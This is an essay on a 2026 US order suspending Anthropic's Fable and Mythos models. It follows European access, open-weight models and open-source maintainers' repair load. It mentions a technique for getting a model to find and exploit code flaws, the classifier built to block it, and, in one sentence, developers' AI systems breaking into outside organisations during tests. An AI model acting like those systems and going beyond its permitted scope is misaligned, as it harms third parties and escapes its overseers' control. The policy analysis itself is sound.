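Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already known. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws. These models included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which an order addressed to Anthropic could not affect. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

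If Anthropic's account is right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. But outsiders had little from the government to compare that account with. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published its order, its reasons or its legal basis. Without the government's arguments, outsiders could make little use of Goldman's tests for choosing between experts.

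The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on laws about emerging technologies and about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The law firm said that treating an AI model as a controlled technology was new, as was treating its use over the internet as an export. The department had given the opposite advice about remote access to software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

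### How the company got its models back

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence, but many foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos.

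In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about failed safeguards and computing power for official research. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said this blocked more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. The classifier treats all users alike, whatever their nationality. The order probably mentioned nationality because export law was the power Lutnick had available.

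Lutnick's power to shut off the models made him one of Glasswing's maintainers in June, although he had no part in building Mythos. In a sense, Anthropic became one of the protected, since its whole business depended on a decision it couldn't control. Emerson's equation explains Anthropic's concessions, because the company badly needed permission that only the government could give, and the government could wait.

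If freedom is non-interference, the order reduced the freedom of Anthropic and its customers for a few weeks. Republican political theorists would add that they were still not fully free in July, because Lutnick or his successor could write another letter. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the rules as still ad hoc. Anthropic said it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a fair and open process. Such a law would limit the power of both the company and the minister.

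Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often. Suppose the company loses 1 unit by wrongly blocking a request and 99 by allowing a dangerous one. Under the alarm rule, it should block requests with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If allowing a dangerous request might also lead the government to shut the model down again, and this raises the loss to 999, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. The lower threshold would be sensible for the company, but much of the burden of the extra blocking would fall on people such as a hospital programmer who only wants to check her own code. She would still get some help, because Fable passes blocked requests to a weaker model.

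### Europe waits for access

European governments had been waiting since April. The Decoder reported that POLITICO had asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's said it had opened talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model, but Britain's AISI had. AISI had £100 million of public money and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire specialists. AISI probably got early access because it could offer tests that a developer would want.

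EU law did little to help European agencies that wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Laura Caroli, who worked on the EU's AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the European market, where binding obligations would have applied. From 2 August the European Commission could fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or make them withdraw a model from sale. These powers are useful for keeping a dangerous model out of Europe, which was the opposite of what the agencies wanted.

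In May, members of the European Parliament complained about this position. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* quotes the Czech member Markéta Gregorová, who deplored Europe's "strategic dependence" and wanted access to Mythos "at any cost". Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted a defence built in Europe on European technology, such as the French company Mistral's.

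The European Commission responded on 7 July with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which it complains that developers often don't reveal how they decide who gets access. It promises guidance by the end of 2026 on how they should choose which European organisations get it, with separate criteria for bodies such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers. The guidance will include a plan in case a company or foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly, the kind of coalition Emerson recommended to the weaker side in an unequal relationship.

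The guidance will put no new duties on developers, and The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* pointed out that the whole plan has no legal force. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, judged that the plan offered mostly recommendations. The planned testing platform is also limited, because organisations must arrange their own access to the models they want to test. An agency that Anthropic has turned down, or that Washington has cut off, could not use the platform to test the models it was denied.

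Building a European rival would be a more lasting answer, but the Commission estimates that it would cost hundreds of billions of euros. The Record lists two of the plan's public commitments, €200 million and €100 million, which together would cover 0.15 per cent of the cost if the total were €200 billion. The Commission hopes that private investors will supply much of the rest, and warns that otherwise Europe will keep using systems "that others can suddenly switch off".

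In late May, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides spent months discussing what kind of access it would have, and the American order complicated the talks. On 10 September, five months after the first partners were announced, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. A newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed by then, but ENISA did not get it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Britain's institute didn't get it either, according to a person familiar with the matter, which suggests that good relations with a maintainer don't guarantee access to the next version.

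Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced on 21 August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, the company's product for checking code, and would soon be in its partners' security tools. On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access. All three include Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing's members will move into one of them. An application process is fairer than a private invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

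### Arguments over the restrictions

The best case for restricting Mythos is that the same skill can be used for attack and defence. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everybody in April, attackers could have started using it that day, while defenders would have needed weeks to write and install repairs. AI systems could also do harm without being misused by customers. In 2026, developers' own systems broke into outside organisations during tests.

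Critics accepted much of this but objected to who was deciding. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told POLITICO he was deeply concerned that technology companies, not regulators, were choosing how to handle these risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was similarly worried about private control of such influential models. In June a regulator did take over, and the process became more secretive. Moving the power from a company to a minister did not remove the problem, because neither gave the people being protected a hearing. Public criteria and a right of appeal would help more, whoever decides.

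Restricting Mythos may also have been good marketing, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells customers how capable it is. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public weeks before the June order, when its latest valuation was above $900 billion. It also set a price for Mythos that partners would pay once their free credits ran out. But the British tests and Mozilla's repairs show that the model's abilities were real, and a company that only wanted attention could have sold Mythos to far more people. The commercial motive is a good reason to ask for outside evidence, but it doesn't show that the restriction was wrong.

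OpenAI adopted much the same policy for its own model, GPT-6 Astra, with a restricted version for the public and a more capable one for approved defenders. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety rules, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities. The version it began to release two days later refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

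A second supplier makes defenders less dependent on the first. ENISA had Astra before it had Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But both companies answer to the US government. On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved a list of organisations for Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Having two suppliers therefore protects a European hospital if one company fails or treats it badly, but gives it much less protection against an order from Washington.

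### Models that nobody can switch off

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer cannot withdraw it. AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. On that estimate, counting from April, a model with Mythos Preview's skills should be free to download between August and November 2026. Anthropic's forecast in June was slightly slower, as it expected many other companies to have models with those skills within six to twelve months.

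A lag of a few months can still make a large difference. The Commission cites AISI research suggesting that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone doubles within months. If that length doubles every four months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 30 per cent as long.

How much the delay matters depends on who is attacking. A hospital using the best open-weight model is roughly level with criminals using the same model, but it may be well behind a foreign intelligence service that has a better one. The delay also matters less for old flaws. Finding the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD in November would have been as useful as finding it in April, provided no attacker found it first.

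Open-weight models therefore weaken the fifth premise, that people can neither leave nor replace their maintainers. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, so the Fort Worth diocese is unlikely to do it itself. Its web host could, though. The diocese would then depend on its host, but it could switch to another.

Attackers gain the same freedom, because a developer can suspend a criminal's account but can't recall a model the criminal has downloaded. As with DNA screening, Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions work only until somebody releases an equally capable model without them. The restrictions mainly give defenders time, which helps only if they use it to make repairs.

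### Who writes the repairs

By 22 May Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. It had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. The company said the number of patches was low partly because many reports were recent and it had probably missed some repairs that maintainers had not announced. But it also accepted that Mythos was adding work to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

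Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. A lone volunteer who received reports of ten serious flaws at once and fixed them one at a time would finish six before the deadline. If an AI model halved the time for each repair, the volunteer would finish all ten with nearly three weeks to spare.

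Companies have already had some of this benefit. In three weeks, businesses using Claude Security with a weaker model than Mythos patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually have to go through volunteers. So part of the shortage is of people who have the authority and knowledge to approve a change. If volunteers approve AI-written repairs they don't understand, they will meet more deadlines, but they will also risk what Wheeler described, a project with named maintainers but nobody who can fix it.

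At first, Anthropic mainly funded the search for flaws. In April it offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because they were for its own product. The resulting reports created unpaid work for many of the people who received them. In August the company launched a $35 million fund for open-source security, almost nine times the size of its April donations. The fund could make a real difference if it pays for maintainers' time, since many of them were unpaid even before the extra reports arrived.

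AI may also make it easier to replace maintainers. In the earlier example, a $600,000 fork was worthwhile only if at least 300 parishes shared it. If AI let one engineer do the work of three for $200,000, 100 parishes would be enough. Nobody has yet shown that one engineer could do this safely. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about finding flaws, which is much easier to test than maintaining a library for ten years.

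For now, AI is making organisations less dependent on experts to find software flaws, but more dependent on the few maintainers who fix them. Within months, organisations may be able to find flaws as well as Mythos Preview did without needing permission from Anthropic or OpenAI. Everyone who runs such a model on a popular library will send the results to the same few maintainers. Attackers can run it too, so a reported flaw that is waiting to be fixed is more dangerous than it would have been a year earlier.
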